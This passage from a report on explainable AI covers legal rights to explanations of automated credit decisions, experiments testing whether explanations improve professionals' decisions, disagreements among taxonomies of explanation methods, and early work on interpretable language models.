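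The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for denying them credit. Cheon and colleagues report that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recommends giving up to four reasons, and that lenders typically choose them with attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME. The reasons are meant to help applicants detect discrimination, correct errors and improve their chances. But a notice can correctly list "length of credit history" as a principal reason without giving the applicant a way to change the decision.

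On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Case C-203/22 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the regulation contained no such binding right. In the case, a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that people subject to such decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

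The Court added that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though it need not describe changes the person could make. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those a person makes with a system's help. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, not the one that built it, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk,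 according to the trade body Leaseurope. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

The start date of the right in Article 86 is open to argument. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that an amending law has moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns companies against assuming a blanket extension. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. A lender could reply that Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is also postponed, so the right has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

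## Whether explanations help professionals decide

Unlike the refused applicant, a loan officer who reviews the file has to judge whether the model's recommendation is right in this case, and what to do if it isn't. Researchers have studied how to produce explanations far more than what professionals do with them, and often assume that an explanation will help.

### What users would do with an explanation

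Mansi and Riedl (2023), in *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, searched the literature for the actions that explanations are meant to prompt. From 11 papers they identified 10 categories of information and matched each with three types of action. Mental actions change what a user understands or believes, such as whether to keep relying on a system. Actions within the system include requesting more information or reporting a bias. External actions take place outside it, such as asking a colleague. They found many mental actions in the papers, but only 7 distinct actions within the system and 6 outside it.

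In January 2026, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, reported what users themselves had told them. Nine doctors looked at a mock-up of a system that recommends drug doses, and five computer science teachers looked at one that places students in courses. In interviews averaging 72 minutes, they thought aloud about how they would reach a decision. The researchers sorted their answers into 12 categories of information and 60 kinds of action:

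| Class of action | Kinds | Mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental | 30 | 2,190 | Compare the output with other knowledge; decide whether to use the system |
| Within the system | 13 | 200 | Correct an error in the data; request an audit |
| External | 17 | 270 | Consult a colleague; stop using the system |

Two of the 12 categories, how a person's data led to the output and how different data would change it, resemble what feature attributions and counterfactual explanations provide. Most of the others have little to do with the model's calculation. Participants most often mentioned checking a recommendation against outside sources they trusted, such as clinical guidelines or teaching standards. They also wanted to know who had built the system, and whether other users had accepted its advice and why. One doctor said they would weigh a pain specialist's rejection of the advice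 differently from a third-year resident's. Another wanted the price of each drug, to judge whether a patient could afford to keep taking it. A teacher needed corrections to take effect before the deadline for placing students.

For a loan officer, the equivalents might be the lender's written policy, colleagues' notes on similar cases, and the phone number of someone who can fix a wrong record, none of which a better attribution method would provide.

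The participants described what they would do with a static picture, so the study can't show what they would do at work. The picture included a search bar linked to research papers and professional standards, which many participants relied on heavily, and this probably helped make outside sources the most popular category. Mansi and colleagues call their findings formative and note that they concentrated on written explanations, whereas a radiologist might need images.

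Mansi and colleagues' decision to count mental changes as actions is more contentious. When they asked one doctor what he or she would do with information about the model's variables, the doctor said it would increase their trust in the application, and conceded that this was "not an active verb". The researchers reply that beliefs guide what people do next, which is reasonable. But if extra trust counts as an action, an explanation that leads a doctor to accept the wrong dose is actionable too. Counting actions is useful for designing a system, but it doesn't show whether the system leads to better decisions.

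### Rating actionability with a questionnaire

Singh and colleagues tried to make actionability measurable. They call an explanation actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision, which is narrower than the definition used here. Starting from 22 questions, which they based on instruments from fields such as patient education and computer security, they arrived at seven statements for people to rate:

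1. The information is clear and easy to understand.
2. It helps me understand the reasons for the decision.
3. It is relevant to my circumstances.
4. It is socially appropriate.
5. It lets me find and correct misunderstandings about my situation.
6. It lets me identify at least one feasible action.
7. It lets me break an action into explicit steps.

To validate the questionnaire, researchers divided 165 online workers into two groups. Both groups read explanations of loan decisions or of predictions that an employee would resign. Some explanations showed a typical case from the data, some were counterfactual, and some were directive, recommending specific actions. One group saw the explanations in pairs and picked the more actionable one, without being told what "actionable" meant. This group preferred directive explanations to counterfactual ones, and counterfactual ones to typical cases.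 The other group rated single explanations with the questionnaire.

Both groups rated directive explanations significantly higher than typical cases, on all seven statements for loans and on five for employees. Directive and counterfactual explanations differed significantly on only two statements for loans and one for employees. The statement about explicit steps was the only one on which they differed in both settings, and this is weak evidence because a directive explanation more or less consists of steps.

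In the employee scenarios, participants played the worker's supervisor, and the statements about personal relevance and social appropriateness did not distinguish between the explanations. A questionnaire for professionals who act on someone else's behalf may therefore need different statements. Singh and colleagues also stress that the questionnaire measures perceived actionability. They did not test whether people who rate an explanation highly go on to act on it successfully.

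### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim had set out in 2017 how researchers could test explanations, and what they could claim afterwards. Their three levels, applied to the lender, look like this:

| Level | Test | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Loan officers decide real cases, with and without explanations | The explanation helps with this job |
| Human-grounded | Volunteers predict the model's answers, or choose the better of two explanations | People can understand and use this kind of explanation |
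| Functionally grounded | Software counts an explanation's rules or measures its faithfulness, with no people involved | The method does better on that measure |

Tests without people cost little, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the measure. For example, a shorter rule list counts as an improvement for readers only if experiments have shown that readers do better with shorter lists. For tests on real tasks, they set the demanding standard of comparing a method's explanations with ones that people write for each other.

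Success at one level may not carry over to the next. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which how well people could predict a model's output using explanations did not indicate how much those explanations helped them make an actual decision. The experiments on simulating trees and linear models are at the human-grounded level, so they also do not show whether readable models improve anyone's work.

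Few researchers test explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128 had tested a method on people, or 0.7 per cent of the total. Many of the 128 simply asked participants whether they found something explainable, and 13 did not report how many people took part.

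The true share is probably higher than 0.7 per cent, because the search terms did not include "user study" and would have missed abstracts that used only that phrase. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at only 7 per cent. They also cite Nauta and colleagues' review of 300 papers from leading conferences, about a fifth of which included an evaluation with users.

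### Early tests with students

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran one of the more careful human-grounded tests, with 32 students who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. The neural networks in the test classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people as earning more or less than 50,000 dollars. Each student studied 16 examples of a network's predictions, predicted its output for new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then repeated the predictions. In a variant of the test, students saw a case and predicted the output for an altered version of it.

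Hase and Bansal fixed several flaws in earlier experiments. They tested students on cases other than the explained ones, because a LIME explanation can reveal the network's output for the case it explains. They also balanced the cases the network got right and wrong, so that students could not succeed by guessing the correct answer instead of the network's output.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation: LIME; short rules under which the prediction rarely changes; edits to the input that flip the prediction; a network's comparisons of each case with typical ones; and a combination of all four. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71 per cent. The comparisons with typical cases raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points, from 63 per cent. No other improvement was statistically significant. Even these two results need confirmation,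 because chance would produce about one significant result in the 20 comparisons reported.

The combination did not clearly help, although students rated it among the best. Their ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped on altered inputs.

### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

Two studies at an online retailer came closer to real working conditions. The retailer's model, a random forest, approves or rejects most purchases automatically and sends the uncertain ones to human analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional analysts decided 1,300 past cases. They first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's risk score, and finally an explanation listing the six features that contributed most to the score. The explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models.

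The analysts were right 62 per cent of the time with the data alone but only 51 per cent with the score, which was no better than guessing because half of the cases Jesus and colleagues used were fraudulent. Explanations raised accuracy to between 57 and 60 per cent, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the real fraud rate of 15 per cent, let analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and used 500 cases per condition. They also added two placebo explanations, one with random features and one with irrelevant ones, such as the last digits of an internet address.

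Their main measure was money. With the values they chose, blocking a genuine purchase of 100 dollars costs the retailer 80 dollars in present and future sales, while approving a fraudulent one costs 300. A genuine purchase is worth 400, including the customer's later business. The share of revenue lost is therefore

(0.8 × value of genuine purchases blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all genuine purchases)

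Accuracy is a poor measure of the analysts' decisions. An analyst who approved every purchase would be right about 85 per cent of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. But if all purchases had the same value, that analyst would lose about 13 per cent of revenue.

| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
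| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| … with TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| … with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| … with LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| … with random features | | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| … with irrelevant features | | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

This time the score made analysts faster and more accurate, although revenue did not change significantly. Much of the time saved came from referring fewer cases, because Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each referral as 600 extra seconds. Adding explanations slowed the analysts down without significantly improving their decisions, and real explanations did no better than the placebos.

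The analysts noticed that the placebo explanations were poor and gave them low ratings. They also felt more confident with real explanations, saying they were sure of 36 per cent of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24 per cent with the score alone. Neither their opinion of the placebos nor their greater confidence had a visible effect on the results.

The experiment can't rule out a small benefit. With 500 cases per condition, chance could shift the difference in accuracy between two conditions by nearly 5 points either way, so a gain of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed. All three analysts also went through the stages in the same order, so the effect of each explanation can't be separated from the effect of practice. But the people and the explanation methods were the same as in 2021, and the changes in the task and in how the researchers measured success were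 enough to reverse the effect of the score and remove the apparent benefit of explanations.

In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for context, such as how the highlighted features had figured in the company's past decisions. They also suggested using explanations to rearrange the screen so they would not have to scan the whole transaction. The doctors and teachers later made similar requests, asking to see other users' reasoning.

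### What later trials and reviews found

An experiment isolates the effect of an explanation only if it compares explained recommendations with the same recommendations left unexplained, rather than with no help at all. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known study of five anaesthetists for lacking this comparison. The anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen better with a model and its SHAP explanations than on their own, but the study did not test them with the model alone.

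In a meta-analysis of classification tasks, Haag (2025) found that people did better with explained recommendations than alone, but that the explanations were not the main reason. The results also varied with the studies' risk of bias. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compared explained recommendations with unaided decisions (4,589 participants) and with unexplained recommendations (7,706 participants). It again found that people did better on average with explained recommendations than alone.

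A trial with 35 neurosurgeons shows the same pattern. They read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5 per cent of the time without help, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a SmoothGrad map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, this trial was one of only 8 studies, about 16 per cent of those covered, with a low risk of bias.

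Some studies find that explanations help. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that they improved task performance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately made some recommendations wrong. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. In some studies, however, clinicians relied too much on the system, particularly when they were short of time or found the explanation very reassuring.

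An explanation would be most valuable when a recommendation is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that wrong recommendations considerably worsen clinicians' decisions and that clinicians often can't tell them from correct ones. Explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but they sometimes made clinicians more willing to accept a mistake. Explanations should therefore be judged by whether they raise trust when it is warranted, not by whether they raise average trust.

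### When an explanation adds something

These mixed results make more sense if we consider what an explanation tells people that they could not already work out. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to detect deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. Few people know which words suggest deception. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, which most can already do without help, and explanations helped little. The reanalysis compares how well an ideal decision-maker could do using people's own judgements alone and using those judgements plus the explanation. For the positive or negative texts there was almost no difference, so people could not have gained much however carefully they read the explanations.

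Similarly, suppose the model recommends that the loan officer refuse an applicant, with a score of −0.3, and the explanation shows that it used an income of 40,000. The officer has just seen the applicant's contract for a new job that pays 50,000. Correcting the income raises the score from −0.3 to 0.1, which gives the officer a good reason to approve. The explanation helps because it shows the officer which input to correct using information that the model didn't have. An officer with no information beyond the file would learn how the model reached −0.3, but would have no better idea of whether the applicant will repay.

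*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and a model together make better decisions than either would alone. It focuses on whether people can use an explanation to check the model's recommendation. For example, a loan officer can check an applicant's income against a contract, but no document shows whether a short credit history deserves a weight of 0.05.

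Information about a model's reliability can also help. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree on a model's mistakes to describe the kinds of cases the model tends to get wrong. In an experiment on predicting people's incomes, information about the model's performance improved participants' decisions, and explaining its strengths and weaknesses brought their trust closer to the model's actual reliability. A loan officer might find "this model is often wrong about people under 25" more useful than a list of how much each feature contributed to a prediction, because it shows which applications to check more closely.

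Prior knowledge also matters. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that when members of the public interpreted radiology reports, explanations were strongly associated with more accurate final answers. The neurosurgeons gained little from their explanations. The tasks and explanations were too different for a direct comparison, but we would expect this contrast if explanations mainly supply knowledge that experts already have.

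### Do the four properties predict better decisions?

Model-agnosticism is the easiest property to assess. In the realistic fraud experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant difference on any outcome between LIME, which is model-agnostic, and the two model-specific methods. There is little reason to expect one, because the analyst sees six features and their contributions whether the software obtained them by querying the model or from its trees. Whether a method needs access to the model's internals affects who can produce an explanation and sometimes how accurate it is, so it can affect decisions only indirectly.

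There is less evidence on scale, because most of these experiments tested only local explanations. Even when deciding a single case, professionals may need more than a local explanation. The most helpful information in the study by Behzad and colleagues concerned the model's general strengths and weaknesses, and the fraud analysts wanted to see a case in light of past decisions. Local explanations may be better at showing why a model gave a particular score than at helping professionals judge whether to believe it.

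Readability does not guarantee better decisions either. In the apartment experiments, people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its large mistakes. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with built-in explanations, since it estimates fetal age by comparing ultrasound images with typical examples. Trust, reliance and performance varied among the ten sonographers who used it.

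Task, user and time account for more of the pattern, as Doshi-Velez and Kim's hypotheses would suggest. Explanations helped people detect lies but not judge the tone of a text. They added seconds to every case the fraud analysts reviewed, which matters at a retailer but might not in a court. Explanations can also be designed for a particular aim. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions in which explanations about fairness made the decisions fairer.

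Almost nobody has varied the four properties systematically while keeping the task and the people the same. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed filling in a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in each cell, then searching it for the factors that affect performance. The existing trials fill only a few cells, mostly with post hoc, local methods. They give no good reason to choose a method by how it is classified, but they are too few and too similar to show that the classification is irrelevant.

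Actionability is harder to judge because it refers to a person and a goal. If researchers call an explanation actionable because people decided better with it, they can't also use its actionability to predict better decisions. They would have to measure actionability beforehand, perhaps with a questionnaire like that of Singh and colleagues, and then check whether people decide better with higher-rated explanations. The earlier experiments give some reason to doubt that they would, since neither the students' ratings of explanations nor the fraud analysts' confidence was a good guide to how well they did.

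## How the four properties combine, and where classifications disagree

Textbooks and surveys usually give a method three labels: by design or post hoc, model-agnostic or model-specific, and local or global. If these labels were independent, there would be eight combinations, but Molnar's definitions allow only six. Actionability does not fit this scheme because it depends on who receives the explanation.

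### Which combinations are possible

A model-agnostic method never looks at a model's weights or branches, so it cannot consist of reading the model directly, at either scale. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) therefore calls transparent models "always model-specific". *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) applies the labels "agnostic" and "specific" only to post hoc methods. Despite the different wording, both taxonomies exclude the same combinations.

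Molnar's earlier scheme also classifies any method that returns model internals as model-specific. This holds even for the lender's model, although two queries about debt are enough to calculate its weight of −0.05. Someone who has only the queries knows just that the score has this slope for one applicant. To call the slope a weight, they would also need to know that the model is linear, which is information about its internals.

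Some post hoc methods, such as saliency maps, are model-specific. Some model-specific methods, such as TreeSHAP, return feature contributions rather than the model's internals. Analysts can also apply post hoc methods to readable models, and may have to when the model is a very large decision tree.

Both local and global methods can be either model-agnostic or model-specific. LIME is local and model-agnostic, permutation importance is global and model-agnostic, saliency maps are local and model-specific, and pictures of what a neuron responds to are global and model-specific. Speith found two surveys whose classifications exclude local model-specific explanations, and rightly objects that gradient-based methods often explain a single output.

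A model can also be readable by design but only one case at a time. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, describe neural networks that calculate a new set of weights for every input:

prediction = θ₁(x) × x₁ + θ₂(x) × x₂ + …

The two-input model has this form, because the weight of x1 is +1 or −1 depending on x2. But a model can have this form and still be very complicated. With a single non-zero input x, any function f(x) equals (f(x) / x) × x, so its "weight" is f(x) / x. Developers therefore add a training penalty for any gap between the weights and the model's actual slopes.

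### Ten methods classified

| Method | By design or post hoc | Access | Scale | Someone who could act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | By design | Model-specific | Global | An applicant working out how much debt to pay off |
| A tree's decision path | By design | Model-specific | Local | A loan officer checking each condition against the file |
| Partial dependence | Post hoc | Model-agnostic | Global | A developer who sees scores fall as income rises |
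| Permutation importance | Post hoc | Model-agnostic | Global | A developer deciding which data to check first |
| LIME | Post hoc | Model-agnostic | Local | A developer who finds that a classifier relies on snow |
| KernelSHAP | Post hoc | Model-agnostic | Local | An applicant checking the record behind the main reason |
| TreeSHAP | Post hoc | Model-specific | Local | The same applicant |
| Saliency map | Post hoc | Model-specific | Local | A doctor checking whether a network used the tumour |
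| Counterfactual | Post hoc | Depends on the search | Local | An applicant who can afford the change |
| Prototypes | Either | Either | Either | A loan officer comparing a file with typical cases |

The last column gives one possible user for each method, but for most methods it would be easy to name someone who couldn't use the result.

Molnar lists counterfactuals as model-agnostic in *Methods Overview*. Marcinkevičs and Vogt disagree about the original method by Wachter and colleagues, because it follows gradients and so needs a model that has them. They call a later method, MACE, model-agnostic because it works on any type of model. But MACE needs full access to the model, because its software must write the model out as logical conditions for a logic solver. By the access definition used in this report, neither method is model-agnostic. An applicant who submits changed applications until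 one succeeds is using a model-agnostic method. All three searches could produce the same counterfactual, "owe 14,000". The ISO/IEC specification avoids this confusion by treating generality and access separately.

The word "prototype" describes what an explanation consists of but doesn't determine the method's other properties. *Methods Overview* mentions prototypes both as part of image networks that are interpretable by design and as a global, model-agnostic way to summarise data. Schwalbe and Finzel also count as prototypes artificial images that strongly activate part of a network. Making these images usually requires access to the network's internals.

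### What each label describes

The difficult entries are easier to understand if each label applies to a different kind of thing. Model class describes a model, model agnosticism describes a procedure, and scale describes an explanation. Actionability is a relation between an explanation, a person and that person's situation.

If this is right, model-agnostic and model-specific procedures should sometimes produce the same explanation, as they did when computing the refused applicant's Shapley values. One procedure should also be able to produce explanations at different scales. For example, the model runs behind a partial dependence curve give explanations at different scales depending on whether the analyst averages them.

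Marcinkevičs and Vogt introduce counterfactual explanations as actionable, but later report a criticism by Karimi and colleagues that such explanations lack actionability. Both claims can be true because actionability is a relation between an explanation and the person who receives it, not a property of the method. A counterfactual explanation can be actionable for a patient who is able to change the habit it names, but not for an applicant whose debt and credit history are linked.

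Scale fits this account less neatly, because an explanation's words alone do not determine its scale. "Each thousand of debt lowers the score by 0.05" is true for everyone the lender assesses. "The prediction rises one for one with x1" has the same form, but in the two-input model it is true only when x2 is 1. Schwalbe and Finzel define scale by the range of inputs over which an explanation is valid, which also depends on the model. This range can differ from the range the explanation is meant to cover, so an explanation may be false for an applicant it is meant to cover.

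### Cases that fit two categories

*Methods Overview* lists logistic regression as interpretable by design, but computing its odds ratios as a post hoc, model-specific method. This is consistent if the first label describes the model and the second a procedure. The odds ratios also show that scale can depend on units. Suppose the lender's score is the logarithm of the odds of repayment, as in logistic regression. An extra 10,000 of debt lowers the score by 0.5, which multiplies every applicant's odds by about 0.61. But the probability of repayment falls from 50 to 38 per cent for an applicant with a score of 0, and only from 95 to 92 per cent for one with a score of 3. The weight therefore gives one odds ratio for everyone, while the change in probability varies between applicants. To summarise the effect on probability, an analyst has to average it over many applicants, a procedure that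 also works on other models.

Molnar's other case is an ensemble of trees with one split each. Suppose a lender's model adds up four of them:

- +0.5 if income is at least 30
- +0.3 if income is at least 50
- −0.4 if debt is at least 15
- −0.6 if debt is at least 30

Grouping the trees by feature turns them into two curves. Income adds 0 below 30, 0.5 from 30 to 50, and 0.8 from 50 up. Debt adds 0 below 15, −0.4 from 15 to 30, and −1.0 from 30 up. The same grouping works for 400 such trees, so an ensemble that looks unreadable can be an additive model with one curve per feature. A tree with two splits can check debt only for people with low incomes, and then no single debt curve applies to everyone.

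The ensemble and the curves are the same function, so no model-agnostic method can distinguish them, yet they belong to different model classes. Model class must therefore depend on how a function is written as well as on the function itself. The ensemble also combines by-design and post hoc interpretability, because the developer limits the trees before training and the analyst groups them afterwards.

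A method called leave one feature out is also hard to classify. The analyst removes a feature, trains a new model without it, and measures how much the error grows. Molnar lists the method as post hoc and model-agnostic, and it does not use the model's internals. But it requires the training data and the training algorithm, not just queries to the model. Its result also may not describe the original model. If the lender's alternative model without debt predicts as well as the original, removing debt does not increase the error, even though the original model relies on it.

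Schwalbe and Finzel add a category for self-explaining models, which output an explanation with each prediction. In one example, researchers trained a text generator alongside an image classifier to justify its decisions. "Post hoc" does not describe this system well because the explanation is built in, but the system is not interpretable by design in Rudin's sense either, because people cannot follow the classifier's calculation. The training rewarded text that was specific to the predicted class, which does not ensure that the text is faithful to that calculation.

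### Why taxonomies disagree

Speith reviewed 11 papers from 2019 to 2021 that discuss or propose taxonomies. Some taxonomies group methods by how they work, some by what they return, and some by separate properties such as scale, while others mix these approaches. The same method can therefore appear under several headings. One example below is DeepLIFT, which traces the difference between an input and a reference input back through a neural network.

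| Method | One classification | Another classification | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Feature importance | It fits a surrogate and reports its weights |
| Counterfactual | Local explanation | Example-based explanation | One term gives the scale, the other the form |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient-based | Based on perturbation | It computes gradients at altered inputs |
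| DeepLIFT | Based on perturbation | Based on the model's structure | It uses a reference input and the network's internals |

For LIME and counterfactuals, both classifications are true because the taxonomies use different criteria. The classifications of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients conflict, even though both are based on how the methods work. McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients gradient-based, while Samek and Müller call Integrated Gradients perturbation-based and say that DeepLIFT exploits the network's structure. Both methods compare an input with a reference and use the network's internals, so any scheme that allows only one category per method forces an arbitrary choice.

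Four of the surveys list simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation as separate categories, as if each method belonged to only one. Speith points out that LIME plausibly belongs to all four. He proposes separate dimensions for stage, scope, functioning, result and output format, many of which allow more than one answer. This removes most of the conflicts in the table, but it puts counterfactuals under "feature relevance" along with attributions. The difference between the two matters to the refused applicant, because debt had the smallest attribution, yet changing it was the easiest way to get approved. Speith acknowledges that this category may need subdivisions.

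Other conflicts come from differing definitions. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, call an approach post hoc if one model makes the prediction and another explains it. Read literally, this definition excludes saliency maps, which come from the gradients of the model that made the prediction. Molnar's definition includes them.

Classifications also disagree about explanations of groups. Suppose an analyst explains why the lender refuses most applicants under 25. Sokol and Flach put this explanation at a separate "cohort" level, between local and global. Schwalbe and Finzel would call it local, because their definition covers a group of inputs as well as a single one. *Methods Overview* describes such explanations as global methods applied to part of the data.

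The taxonomies also have different purposes. Schwalbe and Finzel combine more than 50 surveys and arrange the result by the steps of building an explanation system: define the problem, choose the method's properties, then choose how to measure success. Sokol and Flach want a fact sheet for each method, with more than 30 properties in five groups. They also ask that each sheet state whether it describes the algorithm or a particular implementation. This would be useful for LIME, whose standard code for tabular data is less local than the method's name suggests. Speith complains that with so many properties, readers lose the overview that a taxonomy should give them.

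Actionability has no settled place in these schemes. Sokol and Flach list it under usability, Schwalbe and Finzel mention it as a desirable quality of counterfactuals, and Speith's proposed taxonomy omits it. This is to be expected if actionability depends on the user's circumstances, since a taxonomy of methods does not include them.

Newer classifications still differ. The 2026 review of computational pathology keeps stage and scope, whereas *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Interpretation of Food Models* (Arrighi, Zullich and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on food quality by type of data and form of explanation. This suits food engineers, who know whether they have images or spectral measurements before they choose a method. A quality manager deciding whether to check a product's cooling or its handling can use an attribution that shows which wavelengths triggered a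 freshness warning, but a label such as "local" would not help.

### Finding the categories from results

All these taxonomies start with categories that their authors chose. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the opposite, which is to derive the categories from their matrix of measured performance, with tasks as rows and methods as columns. One cell might record how well a small decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Researchers would then use matrix factorisation, a technique familiar from film recommendations, to look for a few hidden factors that account for the results:

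performance ≈ sum over factors of (task's need for the factor × method's supply of it)

If one factor is enough, and method A improves loan reviews by 4 points and fraud reviews by 8, then a method B that improves loan reviews by 3 points should improve fraud reviews by 6. Researchers could predict which method would suit a new task after testing only a few methods on it. With 20 tasks, 10 methods and two factors, 60 numbers would describe all 200 combinations of task and method.

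The main obstacle is cost, as Doshi-Velez and Kim admit. If each cell took 500 decisions, as each condition did in the second fraud experiment, 200 cells would take 100,000 decisions, or nearly 1,700 hours of professionals' time at a minute per decision. Even then, the results might be too noisy, because an explanation is likely to contribute only a few points, and chance can easily hide an effect that small with 500 decisions per cell.

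Researchers would also need to interpret the factors, because factorisation produces unlabelled numbers. Different sets of factors can also reproduce the same matrix equally well. Researchers would have to guess what the tasks or methods with similar numbers have in common, then test the guess. The distinction between local and global might be one of the factors, or it might not predict anything.

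It is unclear whether anyone has built the full matrix. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) adapts the idea by identifying the factors in a separate task and using the results to guide the design of the explanation method. This could avoid the work of filling in the matrix, but it gives up the matrix's main advantage, which is that measured performance would determine which factors matter, rather than anyone's prior judgement.

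## The four properties applied to language models

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model. The model reads an applicant's whole file, including a letter the applicant wrote, and writes a page recommending approval or refusal. This change makes it less clear what an explanation should cover.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models give every possible next token a score, turn the scores into probabilities, pick a token, add it to the text and repeat. A recommendation of 300 tokens therefore takes 300 predictions, each depending on the earlier ones. Explaining why "refuse" scored higher than "approve" explains only one of those 300 predictions.

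The input has no fixed list of features either. An analyst can shuffle a column of debts in a table, but cannot do the same when one applicant gives the debt as a figure and another mentions it in a story about a divorce. Deleting passages is also unreliable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. If the recommendation changes after an analyst deletes the sentence about debt, the debt may not be the reason.

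Many companies also keep the weights of their strongest models secret and let outsiders use the models only through an interface. The lender's staff might then know as little about the model they use as applicants knew about the old formula.

### Training language models that people can read

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes an attempt to make transformers, the standard type of language model, readable by removing most of their connections. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

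Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for a circuit, meaning the smallest set of units that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

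Some circuits are simple enough to follow by hand. The circuit for quotation marks has 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network copies that positive or negative value to the place where the closing mark belongs.

Another circuit determines whether a list contains further lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If each bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 100 average only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would misclassify long nested lists as flat, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same error. The prediction could easily have failed, so its success is good evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit.

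Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most advanced systems. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and interpreting each of three circuits took them about a day. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

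A concept bottleneck is a less drastic restriction. The model first estimates how strongly each concept on a fixed list is present, then makes its prediction from those estimates alone. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this often lowers accuracy, because the model loses any information the list does not cover.

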